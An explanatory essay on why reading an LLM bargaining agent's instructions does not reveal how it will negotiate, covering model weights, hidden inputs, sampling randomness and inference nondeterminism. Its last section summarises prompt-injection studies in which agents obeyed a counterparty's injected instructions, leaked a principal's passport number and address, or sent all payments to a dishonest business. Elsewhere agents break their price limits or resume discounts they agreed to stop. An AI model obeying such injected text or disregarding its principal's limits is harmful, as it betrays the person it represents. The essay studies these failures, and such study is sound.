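# Why seeing a language-model agent's instructions does not tell you how it will bargain

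## What a counterparty learns from an agent's instructions, and what it does not

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, draws one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that developers usually train the model first to predict the next word, then adjust the weights further (fine-tuning), for instance by rewarding outputs that human evaluators would score highly.

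The same model can act as a tutor, a tax adviser or a bicycle seller. The system prompt usually assigns the role by setting out the model's job, goals and limits before the conversation starts. Companies generally hide this text from users.

An agent is a language model that can act as well as write. The program code around the model, called the scaffold, controls what text the model receives, how often it runs and what happens to its output, and can connect it to tools. In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent had a system prompt, web search, an email tool, a chat channel with customers and control over prices. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context, the text a model can take in at once. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to customers who pressed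 for them. Anthropic guessed that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree, which would put part of the cause in the model's weights.

Agents of this kind already bargain for people. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent. The agents then bargained for a week without asking their owners for approval, and in the market that counted they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle for about $75, the buyer's agent proposed $55, and they settled on $65.

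An agent's principal is the person or organisation it bargains for, and the counterparty is the other side. A principal might show the counterparty its agent's instructions to provide reassurance, deter threats or make a conditional offer. A buyer who reads that the agent must describe the bicycle's faults honestly has some reason to believe its description. A threat looks pointless against an agent with orders to ignore threats. (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores a related device, an extra goal that draws threats towards something the principal does not care about.) A conditional offer could be a lower price for any buyer whose own agent carries a matching promise.

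Conditional offers have support in game theory. Hadfield and Koh recount a 2004 result by the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Programs that can read each other's source code can sustain cooperation in this game, even in a single round. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list mutual simulation and transparency among the research directions for problems of commitment and trust. But Tennenholtz's result relies on source code that fully describes how a program will behave, whereas a system prompt is only one input to a program whose other parts the reader has not seen.

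### Instructions that companies already publish

The nearest real cases of disclosure concern chatbots. Anthropic began publishing system prompts in August 2024. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) records that the first release covered three models and that Anthropic promised to keep the texts up to date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The updates also do not apply to the programming interface that outside developers use to build their own products, including bargaining agents.

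In May 2025 the AI company xAI blamed strange replies from its chatbot Grok on an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to post its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July Grok began posting antisemitic material. xAI blamed a line of the prompt, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from the published history, and he called the company's manual publishing process inadequate. xAI also traced the episode to an update in an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. By that account, at least part of the fault lay in the scaffold, which a published prompt does not show. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the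 date of the last change to the published prompts. An outsider cannot tell whether the prompts had stayed the same for ten months or the company had stopped posting the changes.

A buyer who reads a seller's instructions has the same worry, and would want some proof that the seller is using the text shown. Even with proof that the text is genuine, complete and current, the buyer would still face the harder problem of predicting from it how the seller will bargain.

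### The bicycle and the five inputs

A seller gives an agent these instructions and shows them to a buyer:

> Sell the bicycle. Ask for $75. Do not accept less than $50. Be friendly but firm.

The buyer has learned a lot from the agent's instructions, including the seller's reservation price, the lowest price the seller would accept, which sellers normally keep secret. But the buyer still cannot tell whether the agent will accept $55, because an agent that accepts it, one that asks for $65 and one that holds out for $75 would all be following these instructions.

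To see what the buyer lacks, write the agent's action as

a = f(w, s, h, x, u)

where a is what the agent does next, such as accepting or naming a new price. The five inputs are as follows.

| Input | Meaning | In the bicycle sale | Does the buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | The model's weights | Which model the seller uses, with any fine-tuning | No |
| s | The system prompt | The four sentences above | Yes, through disclosure |
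| h | The shared conversation so far | The offer of $55 and every message before it | Yes, as a party to it |
| x | Private inputs: messages from the principal, retrieved documents, memory, tool results | A note from the owner: "I move on Friday" | No |
| u | The random draw that selects each fragment of text | The luck by which one run accepts and another asks for $60 | No |

The function f is the procedure that turns these inputs into an action, and it consists of the model's arithmetic and the scaffold. A buyer who has not seen the scaffold is also unsure of f. Since that only adds to the uncertainty, we can hold the scaffold fixed here.

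Researchers who build negotiating agents divide an agent's inputs in much the same way. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) sets the system prompt once, at the start of a negotiation over a car. The scaffold then writes a new prompt for every turn, containing the whole dialogue and the current offer, so h grows while the system prompt stays the same length. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's policy as a map from its information to its actions. That information includes the public history, private facts and the agent's beliefs about the other side. The formula above has no separate letter for beliefs because any estimate the agent forms of the buyer results from the five inputs.

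Disclosure reveals s and nothing else, since the buyer already had h. This allows an exact definition. The disclosed instructions underdetermine the agent's action after a conversation h when there are two settings, (w, x, u) and (w′, x′, u′), that both agree with everything disclosed and for which

f(w, s, h, x, u) ≠ f(w′, s, h, x′, u′).

The instructions and the conversation are identical on both sides of the inequality. A single such pair is enough, and the two settings may differ in just one place. Put in terms of policies, s is consistent with several complete rules of conduct that part ways in the same bargain. (Where only u differs, the agent has one probabilistic policy. Fixing the draw in advance turns it into two deterministic ones.)

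The definition is weak on purpose, and it does not make the buyer's position hopeless. The buyer can still estimate the chance of a yes by adding up the probabilities of all the settings that lead to one:

P(accept | s, h) = Σ P(w, x, u | s, h), summed over the settings where f gives "accept".

Suppose the buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to use either of two models, and that with these instructions the first accepts $55 in 80% of runs and the second in 20%. The buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller accepts is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. Rereading the instructions will not improve this estimate, but learning which model the seller uses would move it to 80% or 20%, with the remaining uncertainty due to the random draw. If both models accepted $55 in 95% of runs, the instructions would still not fully determine the seller's action, but the buyer could plan on a sale.

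### What the text leaves open, and what it forbids

A buyer who has read the agent's instructions still does not know what the agent will do, for two reasons. First, the instructions allow the agent to sell at any price from $50 to $75, or to hold out so long that there is no sale. Second, the agent may sell for $40 even though the instructions forbid it.

Evidence for the first gap is plentiful. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 13 agents from several developers received a reservation price as a hard limit and were otherwise free to bargain in any way. Nearly all the leading models closed deals when a deal was possible, but they differed in how much of the available gain they captured. Instructions about manner may determine the price less than the people who write them expect. In Project Deal, some participants asked for hard bargaining and others for kindness. Items from the aggressive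 sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had set. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the effect of the aggressive instructions was no longer statistically significant. Project Deal was one small, friendly office market, and a line like "be friendly but firm" may have more effect elsewhere.

Knowing the seller's floor does not determine the price either. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model haggle over cheap groceries such as a kilogram of rice. In one version, neither side knew the other's reservation price. In another, the buyer's prompt included the seller's reservation price, which put the buyer in roughly the position of someone who has read "do not accept less than $50". With all five models, the informed buyers did worse than the uninformed ones,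 and the seller's share of the gain rose from between 46% and 60% to between 62% and 68%. The sellers, who had only a rough range for the buyer's limit, tended to open with prices above that limit, while the informed buyers made softer opening offers and conceded more. A person, or an agent that bargained harder, might make much better use of the seller's reservation price. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, the opponent is a script designed to exploit a disclosed limit, so the paper presents its estimate of the loss from disclosure as a worst case.

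The best figures for the second gap come from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models acted as buyers and sellers of real products such as cars and electronics. The system prompts gave sellers the wholesale cost and buyers a budget, and instructed sellers to reject any price below that cost and buyers to reject any price above that budget. Sellers sold below cost at rates from 0.31% (OpenAI's o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba). Buyers went over budget at rates from 0.36% to 11.76%. The rates also depended on the pressure in the conversation. When the buyer's budget was a fifth below the seller's cost, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of selling below cost rose to almost 18.5%, and this was the only condition in which o4-mini sold below cost.

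These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones mostly kept to their limits, so an agent running on a current frontier model may sell for $40 only very rarely. But all nine sellers had the same rule, word for word, and the worst broke it about 25 times as often as the best, so the buyer cannot tell from the instructions how often a seller will break it.

### Vagueness, disobedience and difficulty

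Even with precise instructions, a counterparty cannot be sure how an agent will bargain. A seller could replace the vague "friendly but firm" with a complete rule: accept the first offer of $50 or more, and refuse everything else. A counterparty who read this rule would know how the agent was supposed to respond to any offer, but not how reliably it would follow the rule, because that depends on the model's weights. Precise instructions can also be incomplete. "Do not accept less than $50" is clear, but it does not specify whether the agent should accept $55 or hold out for more.

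Underdetermination is different from disobedience, which causes the second gap. The agent that takes $55 and the agent that refuses it have both followed their instructions exactly, so the first gap would exist even if agents never broke a rule.

The bicycle buyer lacks information that a faster computer could not supply, because the four sentences do not contain the weights, the owner's note or the draw. This problem is separate from the difficulty of prediction. Hadfield and Koh rightly stress how opaque these systems are, and nobody can work out by hand what a model with hundreds of billions of weights will write next. But someone who held all five inputs and the scaffold could run the program and see the output.

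### A human agent's mandate

Both gaps also seem to arise with human agents. A homeowner who writes to an estate agent "ask for $400,000, take no less than $370,000" leaves the price open within a range, and the estate agent may ignore the letter. Economists call agreements that cannot cover every case in advance incomplete contracts, and Hadfield and Koh apply the same idea to the goals that people give AI systems. Written instructions may leave even more of a human agent's conduct open than a model's.

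Both sides can do things with a software agent that they can't do with a human one. Software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so a buyer who has read the four sentences can paste them into a copy of the same model and offer it $55 two hundred times. If the copy accepts 160 times, the buyer can estimate the chance of acceptance at about 80%, which no one could do for a human estate agent. The buyer can also try different messages on the copy to find the one that brings the price down to $50. In this respect, a machine's instructions may be more useful to a reader than a person's mandate. But these tests mislead the buyer if the seller's agent runs on other weights or has a private note from its owner. The seller can also rerun the agent, generating ten replies to the offer of $55 and sending only the one that asks for the most.

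A change of weights is also much harder to spot than a change of estate agent. Anthropic ran several versions of its market side by side. In some, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Opus 4.5, and nobody learned which until afterwards. The folding bicycle that Opus sold for $65 went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling. With only one pair of sales, the difference could be due to the weights, luck or the turn the conversation took. The participants' ratings are better evidence that the change is hard to spot, because they scored the two models' deals almost equally for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on average on a seven-point scale.

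Hadfield and Koh credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the insight that a principal can win a better bargain by sending a delegate with different incentives. Later work suggests choosing a delegate who is less desperate to agree. A principal who delegates to a person must choose from whoever is available, but Hadfield and Koh argue that the preferences of an AI agent can, in principle, be shaped quite freely. The bicycle seller could show the buyer four friendly sentences of instructions and run them on a model trained to hold out for $75.

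## Random sampling: the same agent in the same conversation can act differently

A buyer might know the selling agent's instructions, which model it uses, what its scaffold does and what its owner's private note says. If the buyer offers $55, the agent could still accept in one run and ask for $60 in another with an identical context, because its responses are sampled randomly.

### From scores to a decision

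At each step the model gives a score to every fragment of text in its vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier continuations. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose there are only two possible replies to the offer of $55, and the model scores "accept" at 1 and "counter" at 2. The software divides each score by the temperature, T. It then raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

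P(accept) = e^(1/T) / (e^(1/T) + e^(2/T))

At temperature 1 the two values are 2.72 and 7.39, so the agent accepts with probability 2.72/10.11, or 27%. At temperature 0.5 the scores double to 2 and 4, the values become 7.39 and 54.60, and the chance of acceptance falls to 12%. At 0.1 the agent accepts about once in 22,000 runs. The scores can't be divided by zero, so at temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring fragment, and here the agent always counters.

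At temperature 1, the software chooses by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and accepting if it is below 0.27. Such numbers usually come from a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed gives the same sequence.

A real agent builds its reply one randomly drawn fragment at a time. "Deal", "Sure, $55 works" and "It's yours" all count as acceptance, so the chance that the agent accepts is the total probability of all the replies that mean yes. Each fragment also affects the ones after it, so a reply that happens to begin "Thanks, but" will rarely end in a sale at $55. Many newer models write out private reasoning before they answer, which adds more draws. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, and the interface omits the reasoning text from its response unless the developer asks for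 a summary. The price may therefore depend partly on random draws in text that even the seller never reads.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

On some current interfaces, a seller can't keep a promise to run the agent at temperature 0 to take luck out of the bargain. Anthropic returns an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.7. GPT-5 mini accepted only a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

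Even where the setting is available, replies can still differ. The best-known explanation is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that a model's calculation normally gives identical results when the server handles exactly the same set of requests. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given, that processors running in parallel may finish their sums in an unpredictable order.

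A server bundles requests from many users into a batch. The set of requests changes, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The seller's agent could therefore accept or refuse $55 depending on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the choice only when two fragments have almost the same score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence whose next word flips from "eggs" to "butter". Long texts contain many such near-ties. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 fragments, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

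The laboratory then rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix also made the calculations slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the fix.

Later projects have looked for methods that need less computation. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation and redoes any part that fails. The extra computation grows roughly with the share of requests that need repeatable output, so an operator could reserve the method for bargaining agents (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, 2026). *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to control the shape of batches, because most standard calculations already give the same result wherever a request sits in a batch of fixed shape. Repeatable arithmetic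 is not enough, however, if the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results feeds it different inputs (*Vosti*, 2026).

Known engineering methods can thus make output repeatable, but the server's operator has to adopt them, because an instruction in the system prompt cannot produce the same result.

### How much results vary between runs

Several experiments suggest that luck has little effect on bargaining. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, had five models play both buyers and sellers in 160 simulated negotiations over things like taxi rides and flat rentals. Their main score, which runs up to about 100, rewards quick deals that create a large joint gain and split it evenly. When they repeated all the negotiations with three random seeds, each model's average score barely changed, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.0 points on averages of 23 to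 42. Temperature had no systematic effect either. On a subset of 32 negotiations, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 42.4 at temperature 0, 42.6 at 0.7 and 41.9 at 1.

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) found consistent behaviour in a task closer to the bicycle sale. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet acted as sellers who set a minimum price in each of 60 auctions. The researchers ran each set-up three times, and the results correlated at above 0.99 between runs. Prices followed a consistent path at temperatures from 0 to 1. However, these models are now old, and the sellers only had to name a number each round, without a conversation in which a chance phrase could change what the other side said next.

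*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) reports negotiations in which the agents did respond to one another. Five agents negotiated a regulation over as many as 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever they left unresolved. Each set-up ran 15 times. When the agents did not keep a structured notebook of concessions and open issues, 314 of 315 runs ended without a settlement. In a scenario about electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode on produced 15 different sequences of moves and failed to reach agreement every time. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1 made no difference. A counterparty who wanted to know only whether there would be a deal could have confidently predicted the outcome, although 15 failures out of 15 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 80%.

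With the notebook, GPT-5.2 reached agreement in 5, 7 and 13 of 15 runs in the three scenarios. Sampling may not explain all of the differences between runs, because Andric also varied details of the scenario from run to run, such as the amount of outside attention. The finding of uniform failure is stronger because it held despite these changes.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed outcomes, in a repeat of an earlier benchmark where six parties negotiate five issues, such as the height of a tower. Over 20 games with the same set-up, GPT-4o mini reached an acceptable deal 55% of the time and GPT-4o 75%. The parties spoke in random order, so sampling was not the only source of chance. Most of the instability that the researchers stress came from changing the prompt or the game. GPT-4o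 mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% across 16 versions of the prompt, and models that did well in one game did badly in another. Twenty games also give only a rough estimate of a success rate. With 11 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and a buyer who tests a copy of the seller's agent 20 times faces the same margin of error.

In a larger study of repeated runs, *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks with software tools three times. The tasks did not involve bargaining. All three runs failed in 65% of the pairings of model and task, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and the results were mixed in the remaining 22.5%. So when a model succeeded at a task at least once, it also failed at least once in almost two thirds of cases.

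One early mistake rarely decided how a run ended. Lee compared each run with the set of tools that successful runs typically used, and found no clear difference between successes and failures during the first half. Deviations then built up, because one unusual tool call made the next call 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. A long negotiation could drift in a similar way, because every reply the agent samples becomes part of the conversation it reads on its next turn.

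### Stable averages and single deals

The small variance that Liu and colleagues report is compatible with large swings in individual negotiations, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 160 negotiations. If luck is independent across negotiations, the average varies about 12.6 times less than a single result (12.6 is the square root of 160). A standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.0 points in the average therefore implies one of roughly 11 to 25 points in a single negotiation. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but swings of that size would be large on a 100-point scale. A flat average across temperatures also doesn't show that individual deals stay the same, because a higher temperature could produce more good deals and more bad ones in equal measure.

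A firm that buys thousands of bicycles can plan on averages. If sellers' agents accept $55 in 27% of runs, 100 such offers should get about 27 acceptances, give or take four or five. Someone buying one bicycle can't tell from that rate whether the agent will accept their offer.

The closer the agent is to indifference, meaning equal scores for its options, the more uncertain that answer is. The table extends the earlier calculation to other gaps between the two scores.

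| Lead of "counter" over "accept" | Chance of acceptance at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

An offer of $10 probably leaves such a wide gap that the agent refuses in nearly every run. Andric's most uniform results look like this case. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on all 225 turns in each scenario. At $55, accepting and asking for more are both sensible, so the gap may be small and the random draw may determine which one the agent does.

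Bargaining tends to produce these close calls, because a buyer who wants the lowest price the agent will take makes offers low enough that the agent might refuse. So even if the agent is predictable across most of the price range, it may be least predictable at the prices that interest the buyer.

### Rare lapses and repeated attempts

Random sampling can also make an unlikely action likely to happen at least once if the agent faces the same choice many times. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of going below its $50 minimum each time someone offers $40. Over 14 independent attempts, the chance that it never does so is 0.95^14, or about 49%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 51%.

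By the same calculation, the worst of the seller models that Zhu and colleagues tested is more likely than not to sell below cost at least once in nine negotiations, and the best at least once in 224. A shop whose agent conducts thousands of negotiations a day would make some sales below cost even with the best model, unless the scaffold blocked them. Repetition favours the buyer, who can walk away after each refusal and needs only one success.

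This reasoning depends largely on the requests being independent. Fourteen requests in one conversation are not, because the agent reads its earlier refusals before each new reply. Those refusals may make it more likely to refuse again, or the repeated pressure may make it more likely to give in. Requests made in fourteen separate conversations are closer to independent, provided the agent keeps no memory of earlier ones.

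Even then, a 5% average could come from one wording in 20 that always succeeds and 19 that never do. Repeating any one wording would then give the same result each time, so the buyer would do better to vary the message, which is manipulation rather than luck.

### Noise and deliberate randomness

In game theory, it can be sensible for a player to use a mixed strategy, which means picking its action at random with probabilities chosen for their effect on the other side. The seller could announce that the agent will accept any offer of $70 or more, and that it will accept $55 with probability 30% and otherwise end the talks. A buyer who values the bicycle at $80 gains $10 by offering $70. Offering $55 brings a 30% chance of gaining $25, worth $7.50 on average, so the buyer does better to offer $70. The lower offer would be better for the buyer only if the agent accepted it more than 40% of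 the time.

By contrast, nobody chose the 27% in the earlier example. It results from the model's scores and the temperature, and a change in the wording of the offer might push it past 40%. The temperature also isn't adjusted for how much an error would cost. In some economic models of noisy decisions, mistakes are rarer when they cost more, but Andric points out that sampling noise does not work this way. It depends on differences between the scores of pieces of text, which need not match differences in dollars.

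Writing "accept $55 in 30% of cases" into the system prompt may not produce the right probability either. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player of the same kind. Copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Raising the temperature reduced the matches, but models still matched more often than people. The models did better when instructed to list many valid answers and then choose one at random.

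A more dependable method is to have the scaffold, which is ordinary program code, draw a random number and pass the model an instruction to accept or refuse. The seller can then set the 30% probability directly. The buyer would still need evidence that the scaffold works as announced, but the seller would at least have a definite probability to announce.

### What publishing the random seed would fix

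A seller could publish the seed along with the instructions. Since the seed determines the sequence of random numbers, this would disclose most of u in the formula a = f(w, s, h, x, u). An auditor who also had the weights, the scaffold and the full context could then replay the conversation and check each reply. If the seller had to fix the seed in advance, it would also be harder to rerun the agent and pick the most favourable reply.

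The seed is only part of u, which also includes the load on the server. *CoRun* notes that the same prompt can produce different text even when the user fixes the seed and the sampling settings, so an exact replay needs a server built for repeatable output. The seed is also useless to a buyer who lacks the weights and the owner's private note, because the same seed may lead one model to accept $55 and another to refuse.

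If the seed is published before the bargain, a buyer who has everything else needed to reproduce the agent can run it privately, try one message after another, and send only one that is certain to work. If each new wording of a $40 offer has an independent 5% chance of getting the agent to go below its floor, 90 wordings give a 99% chance of finding one that does. Early publication would also defeat the seller's mixed strategy, because the buyer could work out whether $55 will succeed this time.

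The seller can avoid both problems by giving the seed to a third party, or publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and revealing the seed only after the talks. The buyer then can't exploit the seed before the talks end, and the seller can't change it without detection. The seller could still try many seeds privately before choosing one, so it would be safer to generate the seed by combining a number from each side.

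## The counterparty's own words: ordinary wording effects and deliberate manipulation

The buyer's own messages also affect the price. Suppose the seller's agent runs on the same weights with the same private inputs in every negotiation, so that only the shared conversation h and chance vary. One buyer writes "Would you take $55?" and another writes "I have $30 in cash and can come tonight." The agent may settle at different prices with these two buyers, although its four sentences of instructions are the same.

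Every bargaining strategy has to respond to what the other side says, but a written rule specifies how. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues used a baseline rule that gives up 10% of the remaining distance to the reservation price with each new offer. A seller who applied it to the bicycle would ask for $75, then $72.50, $70.25 and $68.23, whether the buyer wrote kindly or rudely, and anyone who had read the rule could calculate the next price. Nobody could calculate it from "Be friendly but firm." The buyer sees every message in h, but the mapping from messages to actions is in the weights.

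The predictable 10% rule captured 29% of the available gain in those tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. A principal who wants a good price therefore has a reason to use an agent whose responses nobody can predict by reading its instructions.

### The first number

People who hear a number before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested for it in price negotiations between two agents. They took 161 items from records of bargaining on Craigslist, gave each side a target price and ran 322 negotiations per condition. In one condition, they instructed the seller to open above its target. The buyer's instructions did not mention this, so it could affect the buyer only through the conversation.

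Prices rose with all four models. The paper's figures imply average rises from 26% (GPT-4o) to 44% (Llama 3) of the gap between the two sides' targets. In one case, an apartment seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750. The agents also filled in a satisfaction questionnaire. In 32 of 50 cases reviewed, the GPT-4o buyer gave higher ratings after the negotiation with the high opening, even though prices were higher in that condition. A principal who relied on the buyer's ratings would not notice the loss.

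An instruction to open high may also change how the seller bargains later, so the first number may not account for the whole rise. But *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that, in its car negotiations, the final price closely followed the first proposed price and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. For the bicycle, this suggests that a buyer who opens at $30 may pay less than one who opens at $50, and might get the lock for free.

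### Tone, emotion and the order of offers

Words can affect an agent even when the other side's bargaining formula stays the same. In TERMS-Bench, a formula sets the counterparty's prices, and a separate language model only puts each decision into words. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparties whose wording gave honest hints about their attitude with others whose wording revealed little. All 13 agents captured less of the gain when they received the hints, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, even though the hints should have been useful.

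This effect is small. If the buyer would pay up to $80 and the seller would accept no less than $50, the largest of these losses is about $1.90. The effect shrank for all 11 models retested with real Amazon products and price histories, so tone may matter less when selling a bicycle with a known market price. Each model also kept a recognisable bargaining style with every kind of counterparty, and the models differed from one another much more than any one model varied across counterparties. In ordinary bargaining, knowing which model they face would probably help buyers more than polishing the wording of their offers.

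Experiments with emotion have less consistent results. In *EvoEmo* (2025), buyers who kept up an angry or disgusted tone often paid less than neutral ones. GPT-5 mini sellers gave way to anger and disgust but not to sadness or fear, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers hardly reacted to any fixed emotion. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) reports that angry buyers won fairly large concessions but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers closed more deals with smaller concessions. Both results could be right if anger lowers the asking price but also makes the talks more likely to fail. However, an agent told to be angry may also make different offers and walk away sooner, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of tone.

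The largest body of evidence on manner comes from a competition run from MIT and reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then met one another in about 120,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.20, so they all had the same weights. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, but among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more. An agent with fixed instructions would therefore have done better or worse depending partly on its counterpart's warmth or dominance.

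The order in which offers arrive can also sway an agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents had to find the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all their requirements. The agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases. In the set-up with the weakest bias, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the leading models. The experiment did not test whether sellers' agents have the same bias. If they do, the bicycle may go to the first buyer who makes a tolerable offer, even if a better one arrives an hour later.

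### Long conversations

In a long negotiation, the model may have to follow the seller's four sentences of instructions after thousands of words of haggling. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how well models follow users' instructions in long simulated conversations, using constraints taken from real ones. As the conversations lengthened, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 40% with several at once. The bicycle seller's instructions contain several constraints, on the asking price, the floor and the manner, but they are in a system prompt, which models may follow more consistently than a user's request.

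Researchers disagree about whether the decline continues. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a bounded random process, whereas other work describes a gradual loss of the original goal. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) finds that adherence levels off after the second turn when the user applies pressure. It also distinguishes recall from adherence, since a model may repeat its constraints correctly when asked and still break them. An agent that tells a buyer its lowest price is $50 may therefore still accept $45.

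Anthropic saw something similar in its first office shop. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when "99% of your customers" were staff. The agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Short negotiations over a single price look much safer. TERMS-Bench allowed up to ten rounds, and one of its counterparties bargained harshly and used pressuring language. Seven of the 13 models committed no serious violation of the rules or of their reservation price in 1,800 negotiations each, and the worst model committed one in about 2% of its negotiations.

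### When an offer reads like an order

A buyer can also write messages designed to make the agent act against its instructions. Ordinary software usually keeps commands apart from data, so a web form that asks for a price treats whatever the buyer types as a price. A language model, however, receives the seller's instructions (the system prompt) and the buyer's messages as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give priority to the system prompt. But that priority is a learned tendency and nothing enforces it, so it can fail when a buyer's message resembles an instruction from someone with authority. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that a model should treat as information but obeys as a command.

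Dylan Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the effect in bargaining with SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Each situation came in seven versions that differed only in the counterparty's tactics, and an automatic test confirmed that the agent's prompt was byte-for-byte identical in all of them. In four versions, the counterparty followed the same schedule of concessions as in the cooperative version, so any effect must have come from its words. Liu ran 17 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models through 1,435 scenarios each. A negotiation counted as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome without going below its limit, exceeding its authority or revealing its principal's secrets. The table gives the average change from the cooperative version in percentage points.

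| Counterparty's tactic | Faithful success | Negotiations with a breach of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme opening offer and slow concessions | −7 | +6 |
| Refusal to move | −9 | +3 |
| Pretext for asking about private facts or limits | −3 | +4 |
| False deadline | 0 | +1 |
| Invented policy or legal cap | +1 | 0 |
| Injected instruction | −12 | +16 |

In Liu's tests, plain lies about deadlines and policies had almost no effect. Injected instructions did the most damage on average, and agents obeyed them in 5% to 57% of the cases where they appeared, depending on the model. One agent handed over its principal's passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance check. The tests covered models of up to 120 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off or set low, and did not include the leading commercial models.

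Bansal and colleagues tested several commercial models by planting manipulative text in businesses' descriptions of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and invented popularity also won extra payments from the small models. A counterparty that knew only the customer's instructions could not have told which of these agents it was dealing with.

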